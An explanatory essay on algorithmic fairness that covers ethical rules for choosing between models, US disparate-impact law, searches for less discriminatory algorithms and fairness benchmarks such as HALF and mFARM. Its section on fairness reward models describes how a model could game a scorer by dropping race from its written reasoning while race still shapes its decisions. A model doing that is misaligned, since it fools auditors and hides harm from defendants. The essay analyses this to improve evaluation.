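If the hospital insists on equal rates, it has to choose Z. The argument for parity is that a hospital owes everyone the same service, and that a lasting gap implies that group B's patients matter less. But Z finds 160 fewer patients in group A than X does and no more in group B, so choosing it is levelling down, which few egalitarians would defend. The hospital could instead discard any Pareto-dominated model first, then choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. This would eliminate Z and select Y.

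Utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer, would count every patient equally and choose X. The economist John Harsanyi supported this kind of rule by imagining someone who must choose without knowing which person they will be. Here, someone who could be any of the 1,000 patients would have an 86% chance of getting care under X, 82.8% under Y and 70% under Z, so a self-interested person would choose X.

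The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a society like one person, who can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Group B's patients get nothing from the extra people X finds in group A. When one group is small, the total can also hide very bad service to that group. A model that found 95% of group A and only 51% of group B would find two more patients in total than X.

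The result also depends on whether the hospital counts patients, which only approximates benefit, or adds up the benefit itself. Suppose extra care gives a patient in group A two more years of life and a patient in group B seven, because group B's patients are usually sicker by the time anyone notices them. X would then add 2,420 years and Y would add 2,436, so a utilitarian should prefer Y.

### The worst-off group, a minimum and weights

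Rawls imagined a similar choice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different conclusion. He argued that people behind a "veil of ignorance", who did not know their place in society, would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off do best, because they might be among the worst-off themselves. By this rule the hospital should choose Y, whose lower rate is 78%, compared with 70% for the other two. Computer scientists have adopted the idea as minimax fairness, and train models to minimize the highest error rate of any group.

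But the rule puts no limit on what other people must give up. If a fourth model found 78.5% of patients in both groups, the rule would require the hospital to prefer it to Y, even though it would find only one more patient in group B and 44 fewer in group A. Harsanyi made the same point in 1975 with an example of two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Rawls's rule seems to give the drug to the patient with cancer. But Rawls meant the rule for a society's basic institutions and said it was not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients.

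T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a less extreme argument for Y. It compares the complaints that individuals could make instead of adding them together. Moving from X to Y raises the chance of care by 8 percentage points for each patient in group B and lowers it by 6 for each patient in group A, so a patient in group B has a stronger complaint against X than a patient in group A has against Y. This argument works only if complaints are about people's chances, because the actual loss is the same for every patient who is missed.

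The hospital could instead set a minimum, such as finding at least 75% of each group. Only Y meets that minimum. Harry Frankfurt defended the underlying idea in 1987, arguing that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, whether or not they have the same amount. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply a similar idea with their minimum rates, which give no reason to level down. A minimum is also easy to write into a contract and to test.

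But the result depends almost entirely on the minimum chosen. All three models pass at 65%, so the hospital would need another rule to choose between them, and none pass at 80%. A strict minimum also gives strange results for models that barely miss it. A model that found 736 patients in group A and 149 in group B would fail the 75% test by one patient, despite finding 57 more people than Y. The hospital could make the minimum less arbitrary by basing it on something outside the models, such as the share of these patients that experienced doctors find without software, though that share might be low too.

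A weighted rule avoids the sharp line. Derek Parfit's "priority view" holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it, but not infinitely more. If the hospital counts each patient found in group A as 1 and each in group B as *w*, it should prefer Y to X when

16*w* > 48

or when *w* is more than 3, because Y finds 16 more patients in group B and 48 fewer in group A. No positive weight would favour Z.

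Critics can question a weight of 3, since no experiment can determine the right weight. Weighting by group is also crude, since a rich patient in group B would count for more than a poor one in group A. Parfit's view is about how well off each person is, so the hospital would do better to base weights on illness or poverty where it has the data.

The first complaint is weaker than it looks, because a hospital that refuses to state a weight still acts on one. If it chooses X over Y, it treats a patient in group B as worth no more than three in group A. Some researchers average the groups' rates and so also pick a weight, possibly without noticing. Group A is four times the size of group B, so this average counts each patient in group B as much as four in group A. Y then scores higher, at 81% to X's 80%.

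### Rights that are not for trading

All of these rules let the hospital weigh one patient's care against another's, at least some of the time. Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" that override claims about the general good. Suppose X finds fewer patients in group B because the developer, to save money, left out the clinics they use. Someone who believes in a right to equal concern would not excuse this on the grounds that X finds 32 more patients than Y.

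US employment law already treats intentional discrimination this way. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that the statute does not allow an employer to defend it as a business necessity. Religion, sex or national origin can occasionally be a genuine qualification for a job, but race never can, so an employer who proved that rejecting black applicants raised profits would still lose.

But a right of this kind does not determine which model the hospital should use. No model finds all 1,000 patients, so all three would violate a right to be found. And if the hospital switched to Y for the sake of group B, people in group A who then missed out on care could also claim that the hospital had violated their rights by sacrificing them because of their group.

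The Supreme Court heard a complaint like this in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better than others, because it feared a lawsuit over the disparity. The Court ruled that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. Rights are therefore more useful for ruling out certain motives and methods than for choosing between the remaining models.

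### How the law avoids naming a price

American courts have a way of handling disparities that does not require a judge to say how much performance a smaller gap is worth. Under disparate-impact doctrine, a policy can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. A case about hiring has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
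3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would work as well with a smaller disparity.

The Court created the doctrine in *Griggs*, the case about high school diplomas. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), it made these cases harder for workers to win by requiring them to disprove the employer's business justification. Congress moved that burden back to employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote the doctrine into the statute.

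Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe how the third step applies to software. A rejected borrower could produce a less discriminatory algorithm, here a credit model that is as accurate as the bank's but has a smaller gap in approvals. For the bank in the original lending table, it might look like this:

| | Original model | Alternative |
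|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 60 | 55 |
| Loans to group B | 40 | 45 |
| Loans repaid | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| True positive rate, group A | 83% | 75% |
| True positive rate, group B | 75% | 88% |

With the replacement model, the bank makes the same number of loans, has the same number repaid and meets the four-fifths threshold, so it has no business reason to keep the original model. By the same logic, the hospital would not have to replace X with Y, because Y finds 32 fewer patients.

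However, although the bank loses nothing by switching to the alternative, five people in group A lose loans they would have repaid so that five in group B can have them. The law in effect counts each loan lost in group A as equal to one gained in group B. The alternative also counts as less discriminatory only because these cases usually compare selection rates. The gap in true positive rates reverses and grows from 8 points to 12.5.

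### Why retraining produces alternatives

Developers can often find such alternatives because of model multiplicity. Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people, since each can be wrong about a different 20 applicants in every 100. If one model's mistakes fall more heavily on group B, the two models will have different selection rates.

A bank can get different models by running the same training program again, because each run may use a different random part of the data, process the records in a different order or start with a different set of inputs. For borderline applicants, the records may support several answers about equally well, so these chance differences can decide who gets a loan.

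Laufer and colleagues show that there is a mathematical limit on how accurate a model can be for a given gap in selection rates. In the lending table, even a perfect model would leave a gap of 20 points. Closing that gap takes at least 20 wrong decisions out of 200, such as approving 20 people in group B who will default, so no model with equal selection rates can be more than 90% accurate. The bank's model is 80% accurate, so this limit alone does not force it to have any gap. Laufer and colleagues also find that models with smaller disparities exist in most reasonable settings.

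The researchers prove that finding such a model is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large instance. The proof concerns the hardest cases and guaranteed success, and the researchers argue that it is unlikely to stop a practical search, so it is a weak excuse for a bank not to look. In their experiments, randomly generating other models sometimes reduced the disparity on new data with no loss of performance.

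The more awkward limit is that a court can see whom the bank approved but may have to wait years to learn who repaid. It might therefore measure accuracy on the bank's old data and disparity on its recent applicants. Laufer and colleagues point out that a silly rule could get perfect scores on both by approving exactly those people in the old data who repaid and all of the recent applicants. A sufficiently complicated model can do this as long as no two applicants are identical.

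No court would accept that rule, but many ordinary models also memorise their training data, and there is no clear line between those models and this rule. Developers normally check for memorisation by testing a model on records they have set aside. In court there may be no such records, because the person proposing the alternative has seen them all. Laufer and colleagues conclude that scores alone cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm. A court also has to judge whether the alternative would probably work on future applicants. One sign that it might not is that it is much more complicated than the bank's own model.

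### When to stop looking

Another objection is that a bank could go on retraining forever and never be sure it had found the best model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping. Let *c* be the cost of training one more model and *b* the value the bank puts on each percentage point it takes off the gap. The bank can stop when

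*b* × expected reduction in the gap ≤ *c*

If another model costs $200 and the bank values each point at $10,000, the bank should continue until it expects the next model to reduce the gap by 0.02 points or less.

The benefit of each additional model falls quickly. If every model comes from the same random process, the 61st has a one in 61 chance of being better than all of the first 60, and any improvement is likely to be small. The bank does not know in advance how much its models will vary, so the algorithm uses the results so far to calculate an upper limit on the expected gain. The limit holds with high probability even if the bank checks it after every model. The bank could show the calculation to a court as evidence that it had searched in good faith.

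Hays and colleagues tested the method on public data about credit and housing. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. When models take little computing power to train, a bank has a weak case that training this many is too much work.

But the certificate covers only one way of searching. It cannot show that a bank chose the right outcome to predict or collected the right information. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing different types of model first, an approach they tried on 2021 mortgage records. Most of these researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation that wants lenders to make such searches routine.

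The bank also sets the price that the legal doctrine avoided, because it chooses *b*. If it valued each point at $1,000 instead of $10,000, it could stop when the expected gain fell to 0.2 points. The bank also decides how accurate a model must be to be considered. If it accepts only models within 0.1 points of its best accuracy, it will have fewer alternatives than if it accepts models within a whole point.

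The law has never settled how much more a less discriminatory alternative may cost. Hays and colleagues note that in 2020 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that an alternative would not be ruled out just because it cost somewhat more.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government is now abandoning the disparate impact doctrine. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the policy to an executive order of April 2025, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The Justice Department revised its civil rights regulations that December. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its standard for housing, leaving such claims to the courts rather than calling them invalid, according to Consumer Financial Services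 Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The Transportation Department rescinded its rules in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the same step for schools in July.

The new credit rule took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not accept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reading of the law. Advocacy groups and companies had already sued by early June (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed another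 case in October, which Rouzer announced on behalf of their lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

For employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would keep the three steps but make each one easier for employers. An employer would need only a rational business purpose for a practice. The applicant would have to prove that the practice, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. Any alternative would have to serve the employer "just as well", including on cost. The opinion argues that without these limits, fear of lawsuits pushes employers to make decisions by race, as New Haven did.

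The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject this in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the doctrine is in the text of the statute, that it has never required racial proportionality, and that the opinion contains no evidence that the doctrine has forced employers to discriminate. They add that the opinion does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) also notes that private lawsuits and claims under state law remain possible.

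The opinion gives companies reasons both to search for less discriminatory algorithms and to avoid searching. It treats the refusal of an equally good, less discriminatory alternative as a sign of intentional discrimination. But it also treats a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A company that trained 60 hiring models and used the one with the smallest racial gap could fit that description. Courts may distinguish between choosing a model before anyone applies and throwing out results afterwards, as New Haven did. Until they do, a cautious company might prefer not to measure how alternative models would change the racial gap.

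### Bias testing in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts more emphasis on testing. Companies that supply high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit, must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act lets them use sensitive information such as ethnicity for this purpose when strictly necessary and with safeguards, which removes one obstacle to measuring gaps between groups. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

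The Act does not specify a metric or a maximum gap, so a supplier could comply without anyone deciding between X and Y. Separate EU anti-discrimination laws come closer to the American third step. They allow a neutral practice that puts a group at a disadvantage only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, and a practice is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim.

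### Who should choose, and what they should publish

Developers are well placed to work out which combinations of results are possible, but that does not qualify them to decide how many missed patients in group A are acceptable for each extra patient found in group B. In a public hospital, officials accountable to the public should make that decision. For private lenders and employers, legislators can set limits and let companies choose within them.

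A vote among the people affected would not be enough. If all 1,000 patients voted for the model that gave them the best chance of care, X would win by 800 to 200. Group B's patients need some way to make officials answer their arguments, as Amsterdam's Participation Council tried to do for welfare recipients. Officials should also commit to a rule before they see the models' results. A 75% minimum is more credible if the hospital chose it before learning that Y scored 78% and X scored 70%.

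Samad and colleagues favour a method that Lee and Floridi proposed in 2021, in which a lender measures how well each model meets competing aims, such as widening access to loans and limiting harm to minority borrowers, and plots the results. This makes it harder for managers to pretend that there is no choice to make, but they still have to choose a model.

Outsiders need the same information to contest the choice. If the hospital announced only that it had cut the gap from 20 points to 6, nobody could tell that it was finding 48 fewer patients in group A. If it published how many patients each model, including those it rejected, found and missed in each group, anyone could work out the weight of 3 and argue that it was too high or too low. The hospital should publish false alarms in the same way, along with its reasons for the rule. A bank that relies on a search should disclose how many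 models it trained, how much accuracy it was willing to lose and what value it put on a smaller gap.

Companies have a good reason to resist disclosure, because a record of a rejected model that was equally accurate and had a smaller gap is the evidence a plaintiff needs for the third step. A rule that required disclosure only from companies that searched would therefore discourage searching, so regulators would have to require the search as well.

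U.S. federal policy is moving the other way. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to publish a proposal to stop requiring employers to file demographic data on their staff. Without that data, the commission would have less evidence for deciding which employers' hiring to examine.

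## Evaluation designs meant to track harm

Publishing detailed results is useful only if the evaluation measures something that affects people. Researchers have proposed several designs that should do this better than a single bias score. Each adds information, but there is much less evidence that any of them predicts harm, and a developer who wanted a good result could game each of them.

### Realistic tasks

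One proposal is to test a model on the kinds of tasks people will give it. The RUTEd experiment supports this, since results on the standard test of gendered occupations were a poor guide to bias in bedtime stories, personas and English exercises. That is evidence against the standard test, but it doesn't show that the longer writing tasks track harm. To validate those tasks, researchers would have to compare the results with what the model writes for real users, and then find out how that writing affects those users.

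Results from one realistic task also barely predicted results from another, so a developer could easily cheat by running twenty plausible tasks and publishing only the three best scores. Drawing tasks at random from records of real use would prevent this, but usually only the developer has those records.

A test of a realistic task can still be artificial. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on résumé screening, among other tasks, using 500 pairs of real job ads and anonymised résumés. To signal a candidate's group, the researchers added a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer" to the résumé. Few applicants describe themselves this way, and a model that ignores such an obvious cue might still treat candidates differently based on their names.

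Each model's score was the share of cases in which adding the phrase changed its decision, from 9% for Claude 4 to 37% for Llama 1B. This flip rate counts a change the same whether it helps or hurts the candidate. Some changes may also be noise. Llama 1B accepted 48% of the neutral résumés, and a program that accepted 48% at random would change its decision about half the time. A program that rejected everyone would never change its decision, so it would get the best possible score.

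### Weighting by severity

The main idea of HALF is that bias in a medical decision should count for more than bias in a news summary. Mekky and colleagues sort nine applications into tiers according to whether the harm can be undone, how vulnerable the affected people are, and how quickly the harm follows.

| Tier | Weight | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medical decisions, legal judgments, recruitment, mental health assessment |
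| Moderate | 2 | Education, recommendations, translation |
| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general chatbots |

Each model gets a score *s* between 0 and 1 on each of 12 datasets. If *w* is the weight of the dataset's tier, then

HALF score = 100 × Σ*ws* ÷ Σ*w*

Mekky and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not predict fairness. DeepSeek V3, for example, answered 77.5% of one set of medical questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by an average of 14 points when the questions contained misleading hints. However, most of the hints imitate common diagnostic errors, such as favouring an illness the doctor has seen recently. This weakness matters to hospitals, but it has little to do with how the model treats social groups.

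The legal test is a better and more troubling example. The models had to predict which human rights the European Court of Human Rights had found that a state violated. When the researchers grouped cases by state, the three Llama models scored between 12 and 25 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, and the other five scored between 46 and 60. The Llama models were wrong so often that they had little room to do even worse for one group, and their fairness scores were much better, at 0.75 to 0.78 against 0.21 to 0.43 for the other five.

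The fairness scores are also relative, because the formula compares each model with the average of the eight models tested. If every model became twice as biased, no score would change. A developer could improve its model's score by having it tested alongside more biased ones.

Averaging all 12 published scores gives almost the same ranking with or without weights. Claude 4 comes first with about 61 either way, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini swap second and third place, and two Llama models swap the last two places. Mekky and colleagues report that weighting changed the ranking substantially, but the figures they label "unweighted" match the models' scores on BBQ alone.

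If severe applications had a weight of 6, o4-mini would overtake Claude 4. The choice of datasets also affects the weighting implicitly. Medicine and recruitment are both in the severe tier, but medicine counts twice as much because it has two datasets and recruitment has one. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are value judgements and invite users to change them, but a developer could then choose weights after seeing the results.

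The weights also ignore how often each harm occurs. Truong and colleagues recommend considering the prevalence and distribution of harm as well as its severity. A mild harm to 10,000 people a month could easily matter more than a severe harm to two people. Mekky and colleagues did not follow any patients, defendants or applicants, so they have no evidence that a weighted score predicts harm better than an unweighted one. For a hospital choosing a medical model, the medical results would be more useful than an average that includes film recommendations.

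### Several measures of the same decision

Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025), in *mFARM*, used records from a large hospital to test two decisions: whether an emergency patient needs immediate treatment, and whether an inpatient should get opioid painkillers. They wrote 13 versions of each case. One left out race and gender, and the others combined four racial groups with three gender categories. They then compared the probability of a "yes" in five ways:

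- whether it is higher on average for some groups
- whether naming some groups moves it further from the neutral version
- whether it varies more between patients in some groups
- whether its whole distribution differs from the neutral version
- whether naming a group moves it more when the neutral probability is high

Two groups can have the same average score and still receive different decisions, as with the job applicants earlier. In the paper's example, a model gives patients in group A probabilities between 0.68 and 0.72, and gives clinically identical patients in group B probabilities of either at least 0.90 or at most 0.50. The averages match, but the third measure would detect the difference.

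Each measure gets a score of 1 if the differences are not statistically significant, and a lower score the larger and more numerous the significant differences are. The mFARM score is the geometric mean of the five, found by multiplying them and taking the fifth root, so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. Adappanavar and colleagues then combine mFARM with accuracy:

balanced score = 2 × accuracy × mFARM ÷ (accuracy + mFARM)

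The balanced score combines accuracy with the mFARM fairness score to avoid rewarding models that are fair only because they are useless, but it does not fully succeed. A program that gives every patient the same probability and always answers "yes" treats all groups identically, so its mFARM score is 1. Half of the emergency cases call for a "yes", so its accuracy is 50% and its balanced score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. That is higher than any of the four models scored before further training.

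| | Accuracy | mFARM | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 50% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 63% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 51% | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| BioLlama | 49% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| BioMistral | 51% | 0.47 | 0.49 |

After further training on such cases, the models scored between 0.68 and 0.80, so the balanced score does rise when a model becomes useful. But it is too high for guessing. This could easily be fixed by replacing accuracy with 2 × (accuracy − 50%), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The useless program would then score 0, and Mistral about 0.05.

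The significance tests create another loophole. A smaller study is less likely to find a significant difference, so a developer could raise a model's mFARM score by testing it on fewer patients. Reporting the size of each difference with its margin of error would remove that incentive.

The study usefully varied how much information the models received about each patient. When the emergency cases contained little more than the patient's age and main complaint, Qwen's mFARM score fell from 0.69 to 0. Hospitals should therefore test a model with only as much information as staff will have when they use it. It is unknown whether a low mFARM score means worse care, because the study compared predictions rather than patient outcomes.

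### Refusals beside answers

Because a refusal can make a content-based bias score look better, Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting, for each group, how often the model refuses and how often its answers are biased when it does answer. They also recommend counting separately the answers that open with a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is an AI. In their first set of prompts, 28 of 160 answers about Americans began this way, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. One of the models, however, refused more often to discuss North Koreans than Americans.

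Other evaluations penalize refusals. In HALF, one Llama model refused more than 6,200 mental health prompts, especially those that described the writer as a minor, and the formula counted the empty responses as unfairness. The same refusal can therefore improve one bias score and worsen another, which is a good reason to report refusals separately.

This design reveals a disparity that other audits miss, but nobody in the study needed the answers, so it does not show how the refusals would harm people who did. Developers could satisfy the audit without helping anyone by training a model to respond with a vague paragraph instead of a refusal, or to refuse every group equally often. Auditors can guard against both by reporting the share of each group's requests that end in a correct, usable answer. This measure would still miss some unequal treatment, such as slower responses for one group.

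### Disclosure and the Fairness Card

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position* that audits often conflict because researchers do not fully disclose how they ran them. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted how often its output contained words from a list of stereotypes.

| Task | Rate for the group with the most stereotypes |
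|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List the points of a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a human resources memo | 4% |

Under a rule that flags any rate above 5%, an auditor who used stories would flag the model for all four groups, and one who used memos would flag it for none. Even when the researchers changed only the random seed, the rate for the worst-off group varied between 9.4% and 12.5%.

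Their remedy is a Fairness Card, a report that would accompany any model whose developer claims that it is fair or fairer than before. Its eight required fields cover:

1. the model and the system around it
2. the intended use
3. the harms in question
4. the groups and combinations of groups tested
5. the prompts, settings and treatment of refusals
6. the metrics and pass marks
7. the changes made to reduce bias and their side effects
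8. the plan for monitoring after release

One objection is that companies would fill in the card, cite it as proof of fairness and carry on as before. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises disclosure without defining fairness, so it would make disagreements visible and let others repeat the audit. This is a good answer if someone has the access and money to repeat the audit. Otherwise the card could easily become a formality, as a published impact ratio can under New York's hiring law.

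The paper also acknowledges that a developer could choose flattering prompts. A Fairness Card would disclose the memo task but not the three other tasks the developer tried and dropped. Requiring developers to register their prompts and pass marks before testing would help, as would letting an independent auditor choose some prompts. The paper shows that undisclosed choices can change a verdict, but no trial has shown that companies with Fairness Cards release less harmful systems.

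### What would justify a difference

Before choosing a metric, Truong and colleagues would have its designers state what harm or benefit is at stake, which characteristics should make no difference to it, and which can justify a difference. They call the last two morally arbitrary and morally decisive factors. Their standard, fair equality of chances, is

F(*b* | *s*, *d*) = F(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

Here *b* is the benefit, *s* and *s*′ are any two groups defined by arbitrary factors, *d* is the level of the decisive factor, and F is the distribution of the benefit. In words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same chances, whatever their group.

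In the lending example, the fairness standard depends on what counts as the benefit and what justifies a difference between groups. If the benefit is a loan and nothing justifies a difference, the standard is demographic parity. If the ability to repay justifies a difference, the standard is equalised odds. If the benefit is an improved credit score, the 20 extra loans that achieved demographic parity fail badly because they lowered group B's average score.

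Truong and colleagues use the framework to examine three metrics of stereotyping, all based on the assumption that nothing justifies a difference. One compares the emotional tone of stories about different people, such as a janitor and an office worker. A gloomier story about the janitor counts as bias, although janitors may have worse pay and hours. Whether those conditions justify the gloomier tone is debatable, but the metric excludes that possibility without argument.

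A company could abuse the framework by declaring a convenient factor decisive. A bank might say that an applicant's neighbourhood justifies a refusal, which would revive redlining. Truong and colleagues discuss a subtler case, in which an AI company gives better service to paying subscribers, which looks reasonable but tends to exclude poorer people. The framework cannot settle such disputes, but it is useful because the bank would have to defend its choice openly. Truong and colleagues leave testing the framework to future research.

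### Following people after release

All of these tests take place before anyone uses the system for a real decision. Auditors should follow the whole process, since women using Barcelona's job service were less likely than men to be shortlisted for full-time jobs but made up about half of those hired. They should also keep testing after release, since the biases in Amsterdam's welfare model reversed when the city used it on real applications.

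Vladimirova and colleagues recommend repeating the same tests after every update, publishing the changes and collecting complaints from users. These steps would catch a model whose outputs get worse. To measure harm, an employer would also need to record who gets an interview, an offer and a job, and a hospital would need to record who recovers.

Such records would let researchers check predictive validity. They could score 30 résumé screeners before release, then see whether the ones with worse scores later produce larger gaps in hiring. The papers on HALF, mFARM and the Fairness Card report no such test.

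However, outcomes are hard to interpret. A hiring gap might widen because of a new screener, a new recruiter or a recession. An employer could separate the screener's effect from the others by keeping the old process for a random selection of vacancies. It could also interview a few rejected applicants at random to learn how many were qualified. Most applicants would welcome an interview, so this is easier to justify than Amsterdam's plan for random investigations, which few claimants would welcome.

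Monitoring can fail if an organisation avoids collecting evidence of harm. A company might stop following people after a month, or discourage some people from applying, so those people never appear in its records. Because monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, it works best with a small initial release that the organisation is willing to cancel.

### When the score becomes a reward

A flawed score does more damage when developers train a model to raise it. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake in the scoring.

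In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) built a scorer that could be used to track harm. They had Llama models reason through about 4,400 BBQ questions, which produced 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased, and the researchers trained a small model, the scorer, to predict the labels.

They did not use the scores to train the models that make decisions. Instead, they had a model reason through each case 32 times, averaged the scores of the steps in each attempt, and took a weighted vote. An attempt with average score *r* gets a weight proportional to

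exp(*r* ÷ τ)

where a smaller τ gives fairness more influence. In one COMPAS case, an attempt that treated race as irrelevant scored 0.93 and one that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.70. With τ at 0.2, the first attempt counts about three times as much as the second. With τ at 0.01, the second has practically no influence.

The method reduced the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without lowering accuracy. It also narrowed gaps in moderating online comments and in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. This is better evidence of transfer than most bias metrics have, because a scorer trained on BBQ improved quite different kinds of decisions. But the main results give only the gaps and average accuracy, so they do not show whether decisions got worse for any group.

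The scorer also makes mistakes that a model could exploit. When three of the researchers labelled samples of the steps, they agreed with one another 88% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini agreed with them only 75% of the time. GPT-4o-mini tended to label any mention of a link between a group and an outcome as biased, even when the reasoning did not rely on that link. In another COMPAS case, one attempt mentioned a claim about reoffending among black defendants but based its low-risk verdict on other factors, while a second attempt used the claim to reach a high-risk verdict. The two attempts received almost identical scores, 0.744 and 0.745.

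Averaging is another weakness because harmless steps dilute the effect of a biased one. One biased step that scores 0.4 and three harmless steps that each score 0.9 average 0.78. With seven harmless steps, the average rises to 0.84, although the bias has not changed.

These flaws do limited damage in a vote because the model writes its 32 attempts without feedback from the scorer. Hall and colleagues suggest using the scores in reinforcement learning as a next step. They also cite evidence that models' explanations often do not reflect how the models reach their answers. A model trained on the scores could earn a higher reward by leaving race out of its explanation and adding filler, even if race still affected its decision. Defendants would be no better off, and auditors would lose the written evidence of bias.

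Adappanavar and colleagues also hope to turn a version of mFARM into a training objective. That version alone would give a perfect score to a model that answers "yes" to everyone, so the objective would also have to include accuracy.

Developers who train on a fairness score need a separate test that they never use in training. BBQ can't be that test for a model trained with Hall's scorer, because the scorer learned from BBQ questions. The separate test should also measure the model's decisions instead of its explanations, and report them for each group. If the reward keeps rising while those decisions stop improving, the model is probably learning to exploit flaws in the scorer.

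### A worked evaluation of a résumé screener

Suppose an employer already uses a language model to screen résumés and is considering three replacements. It first specifies that the benefit is a recommendation for an interview, and that only the ability to do the job justifies a difference in who is recommended. For one type of job, it gives a work-sample test to 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. In each group, 400 pass and count as qualified. The employer then runs every model on the same résumés, with the instructions and settings it would use in practice.

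If a model refuses to assess a résumé, the application goes into a queue for a recruiter. The employer treats rejecting a qualified applicant as a severe error, leaving a qualified applicant in the queue as a moderate error, and recommending an unqualified applicant as a mild error. It reports a separate count for each type of error instead of combining them into a weighted score.

| | Current model | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
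|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended, A | 340 (85%) | 284 (71%) | 340 (85%) | 340 (85%) |
| Qualified and recommended, B | 280 (70%) | 280 (70%) | 280 (70%) | 316 (79%) |
| Gap | 15 points | 1 point | 15 points | 6 points |
| Gap with refusals left out | 12 points | 2 points | 0 | 5 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Severe errors, A / B | 56 / 100 | 112 / 100 | 56 / 45 | 56 / 76 |
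| Moderate errors (refusals), A / B | 4 / 20 | 4 / 20 | 4 / 75 | 4 / 8 |
| Mild errors, A / B | 90 / 90 | 60 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 110 |
| Share of all qualified applicants recommended | 78% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Precision | 78% | 79% | 78% | 77% |

The current model passes the four-fifths test, although its miss rate for qualified applicants is twice as high in group B as in group A. Model 1 has the smallest gap and the best precision, but it recommends 56 fewer qualified people in group A and no more in group B. It therefore fails under the employer's rule against narrowing the gap without improving outcomes for qualified applicants in either group.

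A vendor could try to get around the rule by adjusting Model 1 to recommend one more qualified person in group B. The employer should therefore set a minimum improvement in advance and compare each model with all the others as well as the current one. The adjusted model would still fail because Model 3 recommends more qualified people in both groups.

Model 2 appears to eliminate the gap if an auditor leaves out refusals, but it recommends exactly as many qualified people in group B as the current model does. It moves another 55 from rejection to the queue, which helps them only if a recruiter reads their applications before the jobs are filled. The employer needs to check whether that happens before calling Model 2 an improvement.

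Model 3 passes. It recommends 36 more qualified people in group B and no fewer in group A, but it also adds 20 interviews with unqualified applicants. If the employer could hold only 800 interviews, it would have to drop 56 of the people Model 3 recommends, and some of group B's gain might then come from interviews lost by qualified people in group A. That would be a transfer rather than levelling down, and the employer would need a rule for weighing one group's loss against the other's gain.

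Before choosing Model 3, the employer should repeat the evaluation for each of its other job types, since a pooled result could hide a large gap in one of them. It should also swap the names on some résumés and count how many decisions change in each direction. After release, it should compare interviews, offers and hires with the results in the table. If the vendor later trains the model on these 2,000 résumés, the employer will need new applicants for the next test.
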